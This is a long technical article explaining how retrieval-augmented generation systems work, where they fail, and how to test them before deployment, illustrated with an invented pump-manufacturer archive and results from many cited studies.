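# Why the performance of retrieval-augmented generation is hard to predict, and how to test it before deployment

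## How a retrieval-augmented system works and where it can fail

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions by searching a collection of documents and giving the passages it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. The name comes from a 2020 paper by Patrick Lewis and colleagues. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a survey by Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), describes RAG as the default way to adapt a model to knowledge outside its parameters. A language model's knowledge ends when its training ends, and the training data will rarely have included a company's contracts or a hospital's records. With retrieval, the owner can update the documents without changing the model, and a reader can check an answer against its source passage.

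The document collection is the corpus, the search component is the retriever, and the language model that writes the answer is the generator. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) reduce the basic method to three steps: retrieve the most relevant passages, write a prompt that contains the question and those passages, and send the prompt to the generator. Working systems add steps before and between these, and an answer can go wrong at any step.

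In an invented example, a water pump maker has an archive of manuals, contracts, warranty terms and meeting minutes. One file is a scanned warranty policy from 2021, with a table that gives the P-40 pump 24 months of cover from the date of installation. A new service agent types, "How long do we repair a P-40 for free?"

### What happens once, at indexing

Parsing converts files such as PDFs, scans and web pages into text. The policy is a scan, so parsing it includes optical character recognition (OCR), in which software identifies the letters in an image. Tables are particularly hard to parse. If a parser reads the warranty table column by column, it will output all the pump models and then all the warranty periods, and the P-40 will be matched to its 24 months only by their positions in the two lists.

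Next the system splits the text into chunks, the passages it will later search and retrieve as units. The simplest method cuts at a fixed length. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, the guide to a search service for developers, gives defaults of 800 tokens per chunk (a token is a word or a piece of one) and an overlap of 400 tokens between neighbours. A 10,000-token manual then yields 24 chunks, compared with 13 without overlap, and most of its sentences appear in two chunks. The overlap makes it more likely that text separated by a cut appears together in another chunk. Without it, a cut between the title "Warranty periods" and the rows beneath it would leave the P-40's row in a chunk that doesn't contain the word "warranty".

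An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers, often a thousand or more. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The system stores the embeddings in an index along with their chunks. Many systems also build an index of words for keyword search.

The system normally does all this before anyone asks a question, and repeats it only for new or changed documents. Changing the parser, chunk size or embedding model means indexing the whole archive again, whereas a new prompt or generator takes effect at the next question. The indexing choices are therefore slower and more expensive to experiment with.

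### What happens for every question

Many systems begin by rewriting the question. A rewriter can add context from earlier in the conversation to a follow-up such as "and the P-45?", or remove words that do not help a search. In one of OpenAI's examples, a question about the safety regulations for transporting hazardous materials becomes "safety regulations for hazardous materials", which no longer mentions transport. Tang and colleagues point out that a rewrite that goes too far still leads to an answer, but a weaker one, and that readers cannot tell from the answer where the loss occurred.

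The retriever then ranks the chunks by their estimated relevance to the question. If it uses embeddings, it ranks chunks by how close their embeddings are to the question's. An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers that can be thought of as coordinates. Training has moved questions and the passages that answer them closer together, and unrelated texts further apart. To compare a question with a chunk, the system multiplies each number in the question's embedding by the corresponding number in the chunk's, then adds up the products. Dividing this sum by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine similarity, which is highest when the vectors point in the same direction. Comparing the question with every chunk in a large index would take too long, so software usually finds the nearest chunks by an approximate method.

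OpenAI illustrates the result with the question "When did we go to the moon?" The sentence "The first lunar landing occurred in July of 1969" has no words in common with the question but gets a similarity of 65%. A sentence about eating a moon cake shares the most words with it and gets 28%. A sentence naming Neil Armstrong as the first man on the moon gets 43%, although it contains no date. A passage like this, which is on the subject but lacks the answer, is a distractor. The percentages measure closeness of meaning, so a high one does not guarantee that the passage contains the answer.

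Keyword search compares the words themselves. Its standard formula, BM25, gives a chunk this score:

score = Σ log(N / n) × f / (k × (1 − b + b × L / A) + f)

The sum runs over the words of the question. N is the number of chunks in the index, n is the number that contain the word, f is how often the word occurs in the chunk being scored, L is that chunk's length and A is the average chunk length. Jurafsky and Martin give 1.2 to 2 as reasonable values for k and 0.75 for b. The logarithm gives rare words more weight. In an archive of 10,000 chunks, a term found in 50 of them, such as "P-40", perhaps, has a weight of 2.3 (in base-10 logarithms), while "free", found in 2,000, has a weight of 0.7. The fraction increases each time the word is repeated, but by less each time. For a chunk of average length, with k at 1.2, it is 0.45 for one occurrence and 0.71 for three.

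Either method alone could miss the warranty table. The agent asked about free repairs but the policy uses the word "warranty", so BM25 can match only "P-40", which appears in every chapter of the P-40 manual. Embeddings can connect free repair with warranty, but may give the P-40's terms and the P-45's nearly identical vectors. Tang and colleagues say keyword search is often safer for identifiers, proper names and code, and they consider hybrid retrieval, which runs both searches and merges the two rankings, a robust default.

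The system keeps the k highest chunks from the merged ranking, called the top-k (a different k from the one in BM25). Before making this cut, it may use a reranker, a second and slower model that reorders the retriever's first results. Embedding search is fast because the system computes the chunks' embeddings in advance, but this means it must convert the question and each chunk into numbers separately, before comparing them. A reranker typically processes the two together and judges relevance better. Running it on the whole archive for every question would be far too slow, so it might process only the retriever's first 50 chunks, in which case it can't promote a chunk ranked 51st.

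In the next step, packing, the system assembles the prompt from the question, instructions and the remaining chunks. Limits on length or cost may force it to drop or shorten some chunks, so the generator may not receive everything the retriever found. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) therefore separates packing failures from retrieval and generation failures.

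Finally the generator writes the answer. Sharma (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, expresses the whole process as a sum over the retrieved documents d:

P(answer | question) ≈ Σ P(answer | question, d) × P(d | question)

In this formula, each document contributes the probability that the model would give this answer after reading it, weighted by the relevance score the retriever assigns to the document. A good answer therefore depends on both the retriever and the model. Most systems instead put all the chunks into one prompt, where their effects do not simply add up. For example, an expired warranty policy next to the current one can change how the model interprets both.

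A buyer may see very little of this process. OpenAI's file search tool for developers rewrites questions, splits complicated ones into parallel searches, combines keyword and embedding search, and reranks the results, all without further set-up.

### When the model directs the search

In the systems described so far, the designer fixes the order of the steps, but in agentic RAG the model decides what to search for, how often, and when to stop. If a user asks which Norwegian customers still have a P-40 under warranty, for example, the system must find the warranty period before it can search for installations recent enough to be covered. Tang and colleagues distinguish agentic systems by who controls the flow. A pipeline that always searches three times is not agentic by their definition, because its designer set the loop in advance.

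A retrieval-augmented system can be simple. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) compares one such set-up with other approaches. Its prompt contains the question, the results of earlier searches, and the current and maximum number of steps. The model can then answer, or rewrite the query and search again. The prompt also includes an instruction to phrase each query as a passage that would answer the question, on the principle that a document resembles an answer more than a question.

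Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematization of the research, set four conditions for calling a system agentic: a loop that can run several times before the final answer, queries that depend on what has been found so far, a retriever that the model calls as a tool, and a working memory that lasts through the loop. They model each action as a random draw whose odds depend on that memory, and define the design goal as maximizing answer quality minus a weighted total of the steps' costs. The random draw matters most to a tester, because the same question can lead to different searches on different days. Agentic systems are not always better than fixed workflows. Tang and colleagues note that a fixed workflow may be cheaper and more reliable for simple questions, and the warranty question is simple.

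### Seven failure points

*Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) is the usual starting point for classifying what goes wrong. The researchers, at Deakin University in Australia, drew its list of failures from three of their own systems. Cognitive Reviewer ranks research papers that doctoral students upload and answers questions about them. It indexes the papers as they arrive, so nobody can inspect the index beforehand. AI Tutor answers students' questions from 38 items of course material, including transcribed videos, and entered a pilot in a unit of 200 students in October 2023. The third was a larger experiment with BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions and answers prepared by experts. The researchers put 1,000 of its questions to a system that used GPT-4 to generate answers. The paper gives the number of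 documents as 15,000 in its introduction and conclusion, but as 4,017 in its description of the experiment. The researchers scored the answers with OpenAI's evaluation software, then read every answer it had marked wrong and a sample of the rest.

The names in the table are theirs; the examples come from the pump company.

| Failure point | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing content | The corpus does not contain the answer, but the system gives one anyway. | The archive has no terms for the new P-60, and the agent gets the P-40's 24 months. |
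| Missed the top-ranked documents | The answer is in the corpus but ranks too low. | The warranty table comes 14th, and the system keeps ten chunks. |
| Not in context | The retriever finds the passage, but packing leaves it out. | The table comes ninth, and the prompt has room for six chunks. |
| Not extracted | The passage is in the prompt, but the model fails to pull out the right answer. | An expired policy sits beside the current one, and the model reports its 12 months. |
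| Wrong format | The model ignores the form that the user asked for. | The agent asks for a table of periods by model and gets a paragraph. |
| Incorrect specificity | The answer is too general or too narrow for the user's need. | "Cover depends on the model", when the agent had named the model. |
| Incomplete | The answer omits information that was in the prompt. | The agent asks for the exclusions in three contracts and gets those of two. |

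When the documents do not contain the answer, the system should abstain by saying that it cannot answer from them. Getting it to abstain is hardest when the archive contains similar material, as it does for the P-60.

The list is still useful for deciding where to look for failures, but it can't predict how often a system built today will fail. The paper doesn't report how often each of the seven failures occurred. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the AI Tutor team was choosing between prompts of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, which are very small by present standards. The people who reviewed the biomedical answers were not biomedical experts. They found the automatic scoring harsher than their own and acknowledged that the model might contain more biomedical knowledge than they had.

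The list of seven also omits faults in parsing and chunking. If the parser garbles the warranty table, the failure will look like missing content even though the file is in the archive. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier taxonomies, including that of Barnett and colleagues, relied on bare-bones pipelines and so overlooked whole classes of error that arise before generation. Their own list has 16 types of error across chunking, retrieval, reranking and generation, but it also omits parsing. They ran a fuller pipeline on 3,108 English questions from fields such as finance, law and medicine, and used an automatic classifier to sort the 832 answers judged wrong. It attributed a little under a third to chunking, about a third each to retrieval and generation, and 7% to reranking.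 Only 34 answers were classed as outright fabrication by the model. These shares are rough, because the classifier agreed with human annotators on the responsible stage just 58% of the time. It also attributed errors to generation more often than the annotators did, so if anything the results understate how many errors arise before generation.

A fault may appear in one stage of a RAG system but have its cause in another. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Configuring RAG Systems*, examined 654 reported configuration problems in ten open-source RAG systems. A configuration is one full set of choices, such as the parser, chunk size, embedding model and prompt. In a third of the cases, the cause was in a different stage from the symptom. The most common symptom there was a stage that stopped with an error message. An answer that gives the wrong warranty period produces no such message, so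 its cause is presumably harder to trace.

Barnett and colleagues concluded that validating a RAG system is feasible only during operation. That seems too strong, because the pump company can check parts of the system before any agent uses it. Someone can read the parsed table, check whether it is among the top ten chunks retrieved, and paste it into a prompt to see whether the model reports 24 months. It is much less clear how well these checks predict the answers agents will get to questions nobody tested.

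## Why results cannot be inferred from the parts or from published scores

The pump company may want to predict the system's average performance, such as the share of agents' questions it will answer correctly next month if the agents and the archive stay much the same. It may also want to know whether one particular answer, on one agent's screen about one P-40, is correct. Or it may want to predict how the system will perform under new conditions, for example after the company adds the manuals of a firm it has bought or lets customers ask questions too.

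A good test gives a fairly direct estimate of the system's average accuracy. If the system gets 160 of 200 questions right, and the 200 are a random sample of what agents ask, its true accuracy on agents' questions is probably between 74% and 85%. This estimate is much less useful for judging a single answer, because the agent can't tell whether that answer is one of the correct ones. It may not predict accuracy on customers' questions at all, since the sample included none of them.

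A score in a vendor's brochure or a research paper is an average over someone else's questions and documents, so applying it to the pump archive means predicting performance under new conditions. The company can avoid that problem by testing its own parser, retriever and generator separately, but it then has to work out how their scores combine.

### Multiplying the stages

Suppose parsing preserves the necessary text for 97% of questions, chunking keeps it usable for 97%, the retriever puts it in the top-k for 85%, and the generator answers correctly from it for 90%. The obvious estimate for the whole system is the product:

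0.97 × 0.97 × 0.85 × 0.90 ≈ 0.72

No stage looks bad, yet more than a quarter of the answers are wrong. As a first estimate, work on the retriever has more to gain, since a perfect retriever would raise the total to 0.85 and a perfect generator would raise it only to 0.80.

The product is exact if each rate covers only the questions that got through the earlier stages, and if a question that fails at one stage can't be answered correctly. If the company measures every stage on its own, such as by giving the generator hand-picked passages, the share of correct answers also depends on whether the same questions fail at several stages. With error rates of 3%, 3%, 15% and 10%, that share could range from 69%, if no question failed twice, to 85%, if all the other failures fell on the 15% of questions that the retriever missed.

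A change to one stage can also alter the success rate of the next. Say the company raises k from 5 to 20, and the retriever's rate goes from 0.85 to 0.92. If nothing else changed, the total would rise to 0.78. But the generator now reads four times as many chunks, and most of the extra ones are distractors. If its own rate drops from 0.90 to 0.80, the total falls to 0.69, which is worse than before. The larger k raises the total only if the generator's rate stays above 0.83, which a test of the retriever doesn't measure.

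How much good retrieval helps also depends on what the generator already knows. Zhao, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Fundamental Design Decisions of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, controlled how much of the necessary material three models received on six sets of questions and programming tasks. The recall (the share of relevant documents found) needed to beat a model's unaided answers ranged from 0.2 to 1.0, depending on the model and task. Trivia questions needed near-perfect retrieval because the models could already answer many of them from memory. On up to 12.6% of the samples, the models failed with perfect documents but succeeded without any. The models were Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, so the thresholds will be different for today's models. It still seems likely that a retrieval score of, say, 0.85 helps more in an archive of private contracts than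 in a collection of well-known facts.

### When better retrieval came with worse answers

*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* gives a measured example of stages affecting each other. Bharath Muthyam, an independent researcher, ran one pipeline 56 times on the same 500 questions. The questions came from SQuAD, a dataset about Wikipedia paragraphs, and the corpus held 20,958 paragraphs. In 32 runs, Muthyam combined four chunk sizes (80, 100, 120 and 140 tokens) with four values of k (2 to 5), each with and without reranking. Another 12 runs added noise to the retrieved chunks, and the last 12 repeated some of the noisy configurations with different random seeds.

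Muthyam split the paragraphs without overlap and discarded leftover chunks of about 20 tokens or fewer, which removed some answers before any search took place. With 80-token chunks, this step removed the answers to 23 of the 500 questions. The number fell to 14 at 100 tokens, 9 at 120 and 3 at 140. Larger chunks kept more answers, but they also fill the prompt faster.

The table shows the averages for each k across all chunk sizes. Exact match is the share of answers that match the reference answer, ignoring details such as capitalization.

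| k | Right paragraph retrieved | Answer present in prompt | Exact match | Average prompt length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.726 | 0.699 | 0.455 | 242 |
| 3 | 0.778 | 0.749 | 0.481 | 341 |
| 4 | 0.807 | 0.778 | 0.408 | 425 |
| 5 | 0.834 | 0.796 | 0.367 | 470 |

Retrieval improved with each increase in k. From k = 3 to k = 5, the share of prompts containing the answer rose from 0.749 to 0.796, but exact match fell from 0.481 to 0.367. Dividing exact match by the share of prompts containing the answer gives a rough success rate for the generator, which was 64% at k = 3 and 46% at k = 5. Someone who assumed the 64% rate would hold would have predicted an exact match of 0.51 at k = 5.

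Much of the fall may come from a 512-token input limit that current systems don't have. The generator was FLAN-T5-base, a small model from 2022, and the software cut off any input past that limit. With an average of 470 tokens at k = 5, many prompts were probably close to the limit or over it. The prompt template put the question after the passages, so a cut at the end could have removed the question. Muthyam mentions truncation as a possible cause, along with competition from irrelevant text.

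Length alone doesn't explain the results, though. With 140-token chunks, exact match was 0.260 at k = 4 but 0.454 at k = 5, although nearly the same share of prompts contained the answer (about 81% and 80%). With 120-token chunks, it was 0.496 at k = 3, the best result of any configuration, but only 0.196 at k = 5, where more prompts contained the answer than in any other configuration. A tester who found the best k for one chunk size would have learned little about the best k for another. The study is good evidence that settings interact, but it gives little support for any general rule about how much context a model can use.

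In the noise runs, the pipeline replaced each retrieved chunk with a random one with a probability of 10%, 20% or 30%. From the lowest noise level to the highest, the hit rate (the share of questions for which the retriever found the right paragraph) fell from 0.711 to 0.561, and exact match fell from 0.421 to 0.339. The generator's rough success rate stayed almost constant at 63%, 62% and 63%, so multiplying the stages' success rates would have worked well here. The random chunks removed evidence but left the number of chunks unchanged, and a paragraph on an unrelated subject is presumably easy for the generator to ignore. Raising k, by contrast, changed both the evidence and the amount of text around it.

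### Predicting a single answer

A change that improves the average can still make some answers worse. When Zhao and colleagues asked Llama 2 to reason step by step on a set of programming problems, the model solved an additional 26.2% of the problems but failed on 8.3% that it had solved without that instruction.

It would help to know which answers to distrust. Search researchers have a related technique, query performance prediction, which estimates how good the results of a search are without anyone judging their relevance. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026), in *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, adapted it to RAG, with two targets. Answer quality is how well the answer agrees with a reference answer, which they measured by the overlap in words. Retrieval utility is the difference that the documents make:

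utility = answer quality with the retrieved documents − answer quality without them

A retrieved passage can have negative utility, meaning it makes the model's answer worse, even when it is relevant. In one example, a model without any documents correctly answered that Kareem Abdul-Jabbar has won the most NBA MVP awards. The retriever then found a passage about a player who had won the award a record six times. This retrieval would have scored well on relevance, but the passage left out the player's name, and the model no longer answered correctly when given it.

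Tian and colleagues tried to predict both targets with linear regression. They used measures from the search, such as the highest retrieval score and how close together the embeddings of the retrieved documents lay. They also used the documents' readability and their perplexity, which is higher when the language model assigns a text a lower probability. The last predictor was the perplexity of the answer, which is available only after generation. They fitted the regression on 8,757 questions and tested it on 3,610 others, all from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia. The generator was a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

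The predictions were scored by rank correlation, which is 1 if they put the questions in exactly the right order and 0 if they are unrelated to it. For predictions made before the model generated an answer, the best scores were 0.24 for utility and 0.33 for quality. Adding the answer's perplexity raised them to 0.26 and 0.40. Utility is harder to predict because it also depends on how well the model would have done without retrieval.

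A correlation of 0.40 is useful for some decisions and far too weak for others. If the predictions and the true quality follow a bell-shaped distribution, the one with the higher prediction of two random answers will be better about 64% of the time, compared with 59% for a correlation of 0.26 and 50% for guessing. Suppose that a fifth of the pump system's answers are wrong, and an expert reviews the 10% with the lowest predictions. By the same rough calculation, about 45% of the reviewed answers would be wrong, more than twice the usual rate, so the review would be worthwhile. But more than three quarters of all the wrong answers would still reach agents without review. The company could reasonably use such a predictor to choose answers for checking, or to trigger a second search when searching takes few resources, but it shouldn't use it to certify that a particular warranty answer is right.

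The predictors also need local testing. No search-based predictor was the most accurate with all three retrievers in the study. One, based on the variance of the retrieval scores, had a weak positive correlation with answer quality for two retrievers and a negative correlation for the third. Predictions made before generation also became less accurate as k grew from 2 to 10, whereas the perplexity of the answer became more informative. *Am I on the Right Track?* (2025) extends the approach to agentic RAG and finds that the predicted performance of the model's own queries may indicate the quality of the final answer.

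All these methods need the question, and most also need the search results. They can help a running system handle its answers, but before deployment the company still has to rely on test averages.

### Moving a configuration to another collection

If the best settings were the same everywhere, the company could copy them from someone else and test only the result. *An Analysis of Hyper-Parameter Optimization Methods for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Orbach, Eytan and colleagues, 2025) provides useful evidence on whether they are. The IBM Research team tested all 162 combinations of three chunk sizes, two overlaps, three embedding models, three values of k and three generators on five collections: machine-learning papers, biomedical texts, two sets of Wikipedia passages and IBM's own product documentation. They chose configurations on one set of questions and checked them on another, much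 as a company would before release.

The choice of configuration made a large difference. On the product documentation, the collection most like the pump archive, an LLM judge (a language model that scores answers) gave the worst configuration 0.52 and the best 0.76. The generator mattered most, and Llama 3.1 was part of the top configuration for all five collections.

That held only for the judge's scores. Orbach and colleagues also measured how many of the reference answer's words appeared in the system's answer, and on that measure Granite or Mistral did better. On one Wikipedia set, Granite had the highest average word overlap of the three generators (0.84) and the lowest average judge score (0.36). The prompts may be partly responsible. Granite's prompt requested detailed answers, while Llama's set a limit of 150 words, and longer answers tend to contain more of the expected words. A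 published ranking of generators therefore depends on the prompts and the scoring method as well as the generators.

The best number of retrieved chunks (k) varied between collections. Averaged over all other settings, three chunks got the highest judge score on the product documentation (0.65, against 0.62 for ten), but ten chunks did slightly better than three on the machine-learning papers (0.48 against 0.46). In four of the five collections, the effect of k also depended on the generator. On the same Wikipedia set, the statistical test showed a very strong interaction between k and the generator, even though the average score was 0.44 for three, five and ten chunks. Extra chunks must have helped some generators and harmed others, so that the effects cancelled out in the average.

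In *RAGSmith*, Kartal, Kose and colleagues (2025) argue that such interactions make it a mistake to choose the best component for each stage separately. They searched 46,080 possible pipelines for six subjects, including law, medicine and finance, using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and varies the best candidates so far. The searches typically tried about 100 candidates each and found pipelines that beat a basic one by 1.2% to 6.9%. Embedding search did best for every subject, as did a last step in which the model reviews and revises its answer. The value of query expansion, reranking and reordering the prompt varied by subject. All six collections came from Wikipedia, so they probably differed less in layout and style than the pump company's manuals and contracts do.

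In the IBM experiments, Orbach and colleagues changed one setting at a time, starting with the generator, and matched the result of testing all 162 configurations after trying about ten. They judged each generator by the final answers of a complete pipeline rather than in isolation. Two variants that began with the retrieval settings needed more trials, and one of these chose those settings by retrieval scores alone. Tuning one setting at a time seems defensible when the final answer is scored and the most influential setting is tuned first.

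Which setting matters most may depend on the task. *RAISE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 automatic search methods on seven datasets, allowing each 30 configurations, and six different methods came first on at least one dataset. Some of these wins mean little. On one set of trivia questions, for example, the top four methods were within 0.003 of each other, less than the variation between repeated runs. A second experiment, which removed components or fixed individual settings, is more informative. For the trivia questions, which required searching long documents, the largest losses came from removing query rewriting or pruning (cutting irrelevant text from the retrieved chunks). For questions that required facts from several documents, k mattered more. On a third dataset, fixing the chunk size helped slightly, presumably because it left the search methods with fewer options to try.

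### What carries over

*Machine Learning-Driven RAG System Design* (Orlova, Gubina and colleagues, 2026) tested how well results from one collection predict results on another. The study ran 648 configurations on each of three collections of chemistry papers, about antibiotics, metal complexes and nanozymes (nanomaterials that act like enzymes), with 50 questions per collection. It then trained statistical models to predict a configuration's average score from its settings.

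They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the mean, and negative for predictions worse than that. Within a collection, R² was at least 0.84 on all six of their measures, so average scores are quite predictable from the settings once somebody has run hundreds of configurations on the same documents and questions. The table gives the results for three of the measures when the training data came from a different collection.

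| Trained on | Tested on | Right document found | Scientific facts in the answer | Similarity to reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal complexes | Nanozymes | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Metal complexes | Antibiotics | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Nanozymes | Metal complexes | 0.88 | 0.76 | −0.05 |
| Nanozymes | Antibiotics | 0.57 | 0.61 | −1.69 |
| Antibiotics | Metal complexes | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
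| Antibiotics | Nanozymes | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.43 |

Predictions of whether the system would find the right document carried over reasonably well from one collection to another, as did predictions of how many of the expected facts the answer would contain. Predictions of the answer's similarity to the reference answer did not carry over reliably. On this measure, a model trained on metal complexes was moderately accurate for nanozymes, but one trained on nanozymes was useless for metal complexes. Discovering this difference required results from both collections. All three collections were chemistry papers, and the team used the same software and types of question throughout, which favoured transfer. Predictions would probably carry over less well from chemistry papers to pump warranties.

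Orlova and colleagues recovered much of the lost predictive accuracy by adding about 65 runs on the nanozyme collection to the full results from either of the other collections, which raised R² above 0.8 on all six measures. At half an hour per run, that is about 32 hours of computing instead of 324. In their models, reranking, which many guides recommend, tended to lower scores in two of the three collections.

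Rules for controlling response time may carry over more easily than rules for accuracy, because a chunk's subject greatly affects its usefulness but has little effect on the time needed to process it. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system that learns to choose k for each question to meet a time limit. Its developers trained it on Natural Questions with one model, then applied it unchanged to two other datasets. Compared with a fixed k of 10, the share of answers that met the limit rose by 46 to 52 percentage points on all three datasets, with no change in exact match. The system also worked unchanged with three other families of models.

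Finding one good configuration doesn't prove that the method used to select it will work again. *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (2026) used a statistical model to select configurations for AI agents that operate microscopes. One selection, a single agent with a heavily reduced document collection, got the best score on a benchmark of 53 tests. But the statistical model could not reliably rank configurations on tasks it had no data about. A simple agent without retrieval also scored about as well as the winner on the benchmark, so there was little evidence that the documents helped.

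The finding that probably transfers best to the pump company is that trying around ten configurations was enough on all five of IBM's collections. Even choosing the ten at random worked well, and they can include settings from a published study. Testing them on only part of the archive would save money but could lead to a worse choice. When Orbach and colleagues repeated the exercise with a tenth of the development questions and a smaller corpus, the biomedical results hardly changed. But on the larger Wikipedia collection, which they had cut from about 178,000 passages to 1,000, two of the three search methods settled on worse configurations. A likely reason is that the right passage has far fewer competitors in a small corpus, so weaknesses in retrieval don't show.

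## Choosing test questions and deciding how many are needed

Trying ten configurations helps only if the company has good questions to try them on. The tests of parsing, chunking, retrieval and answers will all use the same questions, so any bias in the questions will affect every result. Each question needs a reference answer and its gold evidence, meaning the passages that people have marked as containing the answer.

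### What the questions should cover

The ideal test set for estimating average accuracy is a random sample of the questions agents will ask. No such sample exists before launch, and even if one did, it would contain few of the rare questions where a wrong answer does the most harm. A practical substitute is a grid of question types, document types and user groups, with a target number of questions for each cell.

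Benchmarks classify questions in many ways. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), which covers internal company knowledge, has ten types, including questions the documents can't answer and questions on which they conflict. *ViDoRe V3* (Loison, Macé and colleagues, 2026) sorts 3,099 questions about 26,000 pages of professional documents into seven types and three formats (full questions, keywords and instructions). The best retriever in its main comparison did better on yes/no and numerical questions than on open-ended or multi-step ones. For nearly every type, it also did worse with keywords than with full questions. A test set of mostly simple, well-formed questions will therefore tend to produce a high score.

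Six types would cover most of what the pump company needs. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Question type | Example | Share of expected use | Cost of an error | Test questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | What is the P-40's maximum pressure? | 45% | Moderate | 100 | 92 |
| Table lookup | How long is the P-40's warranty? | 25% | High | 90 | 75 |
| Comparison | Does the P-40 or the P-45 need new seals more often? | 10% | Low | 50 | 38 |
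| Multi-document | Which of our Norwegian contracts exclude frost damage? | 8% | High | 60 | 36 |
| Out of date | What is the call-out fee? (The archive has two price lists.) | 7% | Moderate | 50 | 28 |
| Unanswerable | How long is the P-60's warranty? | 5% | High | 50 | 25 |

Multi-document questions make up 8% of expected use but 15% of the test, because a mistake about a contract is expensive. This means the raw score, 294 out of 400 or 73.5%, understates accuracy in normal use. To correct for this, the company multiplies the accuracy for each type by its share of use and adds up the results:

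0.45 × 0.92 + 0.25 × 0.83 + 0.10 × 0.76 + 0.08 × 0.60 + 0.07 × 0.56 + 0.05 × 0.50 ≈ 0.81

It should still report the accuracy for each type, since an average of 81% hides the fact that half the unanswerable questions went wrong.

With four document types and three user groups, the full grid has 72 cells. The company doesn't need 50 questions in each, which would total 3,600. Some cells are nearly empty in practice (meeting minutes contain few tables), and the company can set a target for each document type and user group separately, then check that no important combination is missing. User groups matter mainly because they word questions differently. A new agent asks about free repairs, while a technician might type "P-40 warranty period".

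Out-of-date and unanswerable questions usually have to be made on purpose. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* bases its conflicting-information questions on pairs of near-duplicate documents created for that purpose. The pump company already has such pairs in its old and current policies. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) describes generating unanswerable questions by showing the model only irrelevant passages or a single partly relevant one. Someone then has to search the archive to confirm that the answer isn't there. Without questions like these, the company can't find out whether its system abstains when it should.

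### Logs, experts and generated questions

Logged questions are the best guide to what people ask and how they word it. A company without a chatbot may still have support tickets, emails and intranet searches. These records miss some questions, because employees don't type ones they expect the old search tool to fail on. Cleaning the logs can also make the test less realistic, because an expert who keeps only the sensible questions will remove vague ones that a live system has to handle.

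Experts can write the rare, high-stakes questions that logs lack. But because they know the documents, they tend to use the same vocabulary. For *ViDoRe V3*, Loison and colleagues reduced this problem by showing some of their question writers only summaries, as *ViDoRe Benchmark V2* (2025) had done with models that wrote questions. Expert work is also slow. *ViDoRe V3* took 12,000 hours of human annotation, nearly four hours per question, including marking the evidence and writing the answers.

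A language model can generate thousands of questions from the documents in a day. *WixQA* (Cohen, Burg and colleagues, 2025) is useful for comparing sources of test questions because its three question sets are all about the same 6,221 help articles from the website builder Wix.

| Source of questions | Number | Median length (tokens) | Need more than one article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real customer questions, answered by experts | 200 | 19 | 27% |
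| Chat conversations, condensed by a model and checked by experts | 200 | 12 | 14% |
| Generated from the articles | 6,221 | 24 | 0% |

The zero is by design, since the model wrote one question from each article. But generated questions tend to rely on one document even when the question types allow for more. In a 100-question exam from *Agentic AutoRAG* (2026), 25 questions were comparisons, yet 98 of the 100 each took all their evidence from a single document. Writing one question per article also gives every article equal weight. About a third of the Wix articles concern features that the company doesn't offer, so about a third of the generated questions do too, even if customers rarely ask about them.

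The sets also differ in how carefully people checked them. Three experts voted on each answer to the real questions, and two senior experts then reviewed the whole set. For the chat questions, annotators followed the instructions in each answer to see whether they solved the problem. For the generated set, experts reviewed a sample of 250 and found more than 90% of the answers correct and relevant. That is good for training data, but if several percent of the reference answers are wrong, the set is a poor basis for choosing between two systems whose scores differ by a few points.

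### Whether generated questions give the right ranking

Scores on generated questions are usually too high. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, tested a chatbot for students at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. They generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents, and collected 322 real ones from 89 students in a survey before launch. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' 6.8, with some students writing just "Timetable?". The search put the right source in its top five for 82% to 90% of the generated questions, depending on the configuration, but for only 53% to 55% of the students' questions.

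Even that lower figure may exaggerate how well the search worked. A quarter of the student questions with a known source concerned one page, the academic calendar. Returning the same five most requested pages for every question would have scored 54.5%, as good as the best configuration.

An inflated score does little harm if the company only wants to know which configuration is better and the test ranks them correctly. In Kucia and Gawlik's study, hybrid search had a clear advantage over embedding search on the generated questions, scoring 89.6% against 84.9% with the same software. That advantage was no longer visible on the students' real questions, where hybrid search scored 52.7% and embedding search 54.5%. Kucia and Gawlik report that the order changed, but the second difference is only three questions out of 165, far too few to show a reversal. Hybrid search was also slower, taking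 2.7 seconds per question instead of 1.6.

*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) gives more encouraging evidence. It compares generated and human questions on four collections, including two company collections with real questions from users. Each set had about 100 questions. The paper measures agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if both sets of questions rank the systems in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. When the systems differed in the number of chunks and the minimum similarity score, tau averaged between 0.67 and 0.84 on three measures that compare the answer with a reference. With four systems, a tau of 0.67 means that the two sets of questions rank one of the six pairs differently.

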